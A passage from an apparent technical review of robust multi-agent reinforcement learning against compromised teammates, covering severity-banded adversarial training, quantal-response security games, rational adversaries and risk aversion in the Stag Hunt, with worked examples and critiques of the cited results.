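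One of their own experiments also favours hostile training. When they trained the team with a Switcher that caused faults at random moments instead, the team performed much worse. Practising against an opponent that picked harmful moments helped even with unplanned faults.

### Attackers with unknown objectives

Kazari and Dán give each agent a type between 0 and 1. An agent of type 0 is rewarded for maximising the team's reward, an agent of type 1 is rewarded for minimising it, and agents with types in between have other reward functions. The defenders don't know which team member is compromised or what its reward function is.

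The solution concept is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which every player's policy must be optimal after every history, given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

They name three limits of worst-case training. The resulting policy may be far from optimal against an attacker with a different aim. Training can settle at a local solution, so its adversary may be far from the worst one. A team trained against only one kind of adversary may also overfit to it and then fall below its theoretical guarantee against another kind. Only the first limit is an objection to the maximin policy itself; the other two are failures to find that policy, since a true maximin policy cannot fall below its guarantee.

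Training against a continuum of objectives is impossible, so their method, BATPAL, sorts attacks by the harm they do to an ordinary cooperative team, the reference team. If that team earns $V_{\max}$ normally, $V_{\min}$ under the worst attack through a given member, and $V$ under the attack in question, the attack's *severity* is

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

For example, if the reference team earns 20 normally and 4 in the worst case, an attack that leaves it 12 has severity 0.5. The experiments use four equal severity bands. In each band, an adversary learns the attack that most hurts the team being trained while keeping its severity against the reference team within the band. The adversary therefore plays episodes against both teams, and its updates push its severity back if it drifts out of the band. The defenders use a belief network to estimate which member is compromised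 and how severe the attack is.

Kazari and Dán prove a bound on regret, here the shortfall from the best possible return against the same attack. With $K$ bands, a policy that maximises the worst-case return within band $k$ has a regret of at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

In the example, this allows a regret of 4 against the mildest quarter of attacks, compared with 16 with a single band. But the bound does not show that robust training helps, because the reference team satisfies it too. By the definition of severity, an attack in band $k$ lowers the reference team's return by no more than the bound, and no policy can earn more than $V_{\max}$. The bound also applies to a policy built for one known victim and band, whereas the deployed team has to estimate both.

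The experimental evidence is stronger. The table gives normalised rewards for foraging and win rates for a StarCraft battle with five allied units. None of the methods had been trained on these attacks. The stealthy attack does less damage than it could so that it looks normal.

| Attack | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Ordinary MAPPO | Defenders told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, minimises team reward | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
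| Foraging, stealthy | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| StarCraft, minimises team reward | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| StarCraft, stealthy | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

Without an attack, BATPAL did about as well as ordinary MAPPO in all four tasks. It also kept its lead against attackers that simply minimise the team's reward, the case EIR-MAPPO was built for. On the StarCraft map, EIR-MAPPO won 20% of battles against the adversary from its own training but only 7% against BATPAL's most severe one. EIR-MAPPO's training adversary was therefore not a best response, which supports the point about local solutions. However, the evaluation used the same set of attacks for every team instead of training a new adversary against each, so the scores are not worst-case returns.

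BATPAL also stays close to the zero-sum model. Inside each band, the adversary's payoff is the negative of the team's, and only attacks outside the band are forbidden. A private objective such as theft affects training only through the severity of the attacks it leads to. With these bands, designers prepare for mild attacks as well as severe ones, which is one way to give weight to the ordinary faults in the example of X and Y.

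Knowing how severe an attack is does not fully substitute for knowing the attacker's objective. Against the reward-minimising attack, the StarCraft defenders won 72% of games when they used the network's estimate of the type but 34% when they used the true type, about the same as without any belief. Kazari and Dán explain that the type indicates the attack's severity but not how the attacker behaves.

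### Attackers who make mistakes

An attacker that aims for the team's loss may still fail to find the best attack. *Quantal response* models this by letting the attacker choose target $j$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda U_j)$, where $U_j$ is the target's value to the attacker. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a best response.

For example, consider a zero-sum game in which a defender can guard one of two targets, and loses 4 if the attacker hits target A unguarded or 1 if it hits target B unguarded. The maximin policy guards A 80% of the time. The expected loss is then 0.8 whichever target the attacker chooses, so the defender gains nothing from the attacker's mistakes. Against an attacker with $\lambda=2$, guarding A 86% of the time lowers the expected loss to about 0.75, but a perfect attacker would hit B and raise the expected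 loss to 0.86.

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed et al., 2026) applies quantal response to computer networks. A defender commits to a random placement of decoys among 8 or 16 nodes, and an attacker picks one node to attack. The game is played once. It is not zero-sum because the two sides value the nodes differently. The *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium* is the defender's best commitment against an attacker who chooses by the formula above.

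The paper compared the quantal commitment with the standard Stackelberg commitment in 144 combinations of game, assumed $\lambda$ and true $\lambda$, and the quantal commitment scored higher in all of them. The margins were often tiny. In one 16-node game, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points on a defender's score of about −77, or less than 1%. The paper also reports gains of 46% to 175% from a separate sweep over game parameters, which are hard to reconcile with margins this small.

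The advantage comes mainly from ties. The standard commitment makes several targets equally attractive to the attacker, and the standard definition assumes the attacker then picks the one best for the defender. In the game just described, five targets are tied, and the standard calculation gives the defender −76.92. A quantal attacker spreads its attacks evenly over the five, so the defender actually gets about −77.45. In another game, nine targets are tied, and the defender's scores on them range from −63 to −92. There the defender gets about −80 instead of the calculated −63.

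Ties make no difference in a zero-sum game. Rahman and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, since the gap disappears when all the tied targets give the defender the same payoff. The zero-sum case still has the trade-off from the two-target example, where a defender can exploit expected mistakes by giving up some of its guarantee.

Rahman and colleagues fixed the quantal commitment at $\lambda=2$ and tested it against other kinds of attacker, including some that usually or always made the single best choice. Against those, it did worse than the standard commitment by 0.12 to 0.24 points. They also tried a maximin version that optimises an approximate worst case over a range of $\lambda$. It had the same average score as a version that weights those values equally, so worst-case reasoning worked well here once the set of possible attackers included imperfect ones.

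### Partners that merely sabotage

Another objection is that a purely hostile partner may teach the defenders nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) studies games in which agents have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In its first example, a victim has two actions and its partner has three. One of the partner's actions gives the victim −1 whatever the victim does. A partner trained to hurt the victim always takes that action, so the victim cannot improve its return and has nothing to learn.

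They therefore require the partner to be *rational*, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the victim could play. This rules out the destructive action. The victim then does best by playing its two actions with equal probability, which guarantees 0.5 against any rational partner.

To enforce the requirement, the method adds a third agent, the *manipulator*. The adversary trains only to maximise its own reward while playing with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its behaviour so that the policy the adversary learns performs badly when paired with the victim. To do this, it calculates how its own actions change the adversary's next learning steps. The manipulator is discarded after training.

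In the cooking game Overcooked, a frozen agent earned 240 points with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The frozen agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other. The adversary moved anticlockwise, which works with a suitable partner, and the two blocked each other.

In a coin-collecting game, ordinary adversarial training reduced every victim's score to 0, because a partner that collects no coins makes scoring impossible, so this attack could not distinguish good victims from bad ones. A rational attack, which searched for partners with whom another agent could do well, reduced the score of a victim trained by self-play to 0.16, while one victim trained with the new method still scored 0.84. Under a simpler rational attack, the self-play victim scored 0.96, so that attack did not reveal its weakness. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have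 no proof that the method converges to rational policies.

The requirement changes nothing in a zero-sum game, as they point out, because the most harmful policy is also a best response for the adversary. The objection therefore applies to partners who share the team's goal but do things differently. An attacker who controls a robot has no reason to cooperate, and if the attacker can ruin the task by keeping the robot still, a robustness test should show that.

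Unavoidable sabotage also does not distort the choice of policy in the action-adversarial Dec-POMDP. If every policy returns −1 under attack, the attack term is the same for all of them, and they differ only in their normal return. But a policy then gains nothing in this model by preparing for the cook who moves anticlockwise, because neither normal play nor the worst attack includes such a cook. Designers who expect unfamiliar partners need to add them to the model as a separate case.

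### When caution destroys cooperation

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that caution can make cooperation less stable. It uses the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. In one version, each gets 5 if both choose stag, a hunter who chooses hare gets 2, and one who chooses stag alone gets −5. The maximin policy is always to choose hare, which guarantees 2. A hunter who maximises its average payoff should choose stag if the partner does so with probability at least 0.7.

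When both hunters are still learning, random exploration by one can push the other's estimate below this threshold. The other then switches to hare, and cooperation can collapse for good. The obvious precaution is to penalise risk by valuing an action at its mean payoff minus $\beta$ times its standard deviation. But the payoff from hare is certain and the payoff from stag is not, so the penalty falls only on stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, stag is worth choosing only if

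$$-5+10q-10\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\ge\;2$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the threshold rises from 0.70 to about 0.74. Risk aversion therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, which is the paper's main result. The paper's approximate formula correctly gives a higher threshold but understates the increase, because it divides by the payoff spread (here 10) one extra time.

The paper's remedy applies caution to the learning steps instead of the payoffs. The less predictable the partner is, the less each experience with stag changes the hunter's policy. Against a partner with noisy choices, a learner with this change and $\beta=1$ hunted stag more than 92% of the time, compared with about 75% for ordinary PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The evidence is hard to interpret because the paper calls $\beta=1$ risk-seeking in this experiment and risk-averse in another, where cooperation fell to about 50% under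 heavy noise. The predicted benefit is also inconsistent, since the paper lists a new threshold of 0.58 for this game at $\beta=1$ but its formula gives 0.68.

In this result, both hunters can still change their policies and neither is hostile, so it does not describe an attack on a frozen team, whose defenders cannot unlearn cooperation after deployment. It is more relevant to training, when defenders that often meet hostile teammates might give up on joint plans before they learn to carry them out.

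The zero-sum model does not require hunting hare either, as long as designers include the chance that nobody is compromised. If the partner is hostile with probability $p$ and loyal otherwise, a defender who hunts stag averages $5-10p$. This is more than the safe payoff of 2 from hunting hare whenever $p$ is below 0.3. At $p=0.05$, the average is 4.5.
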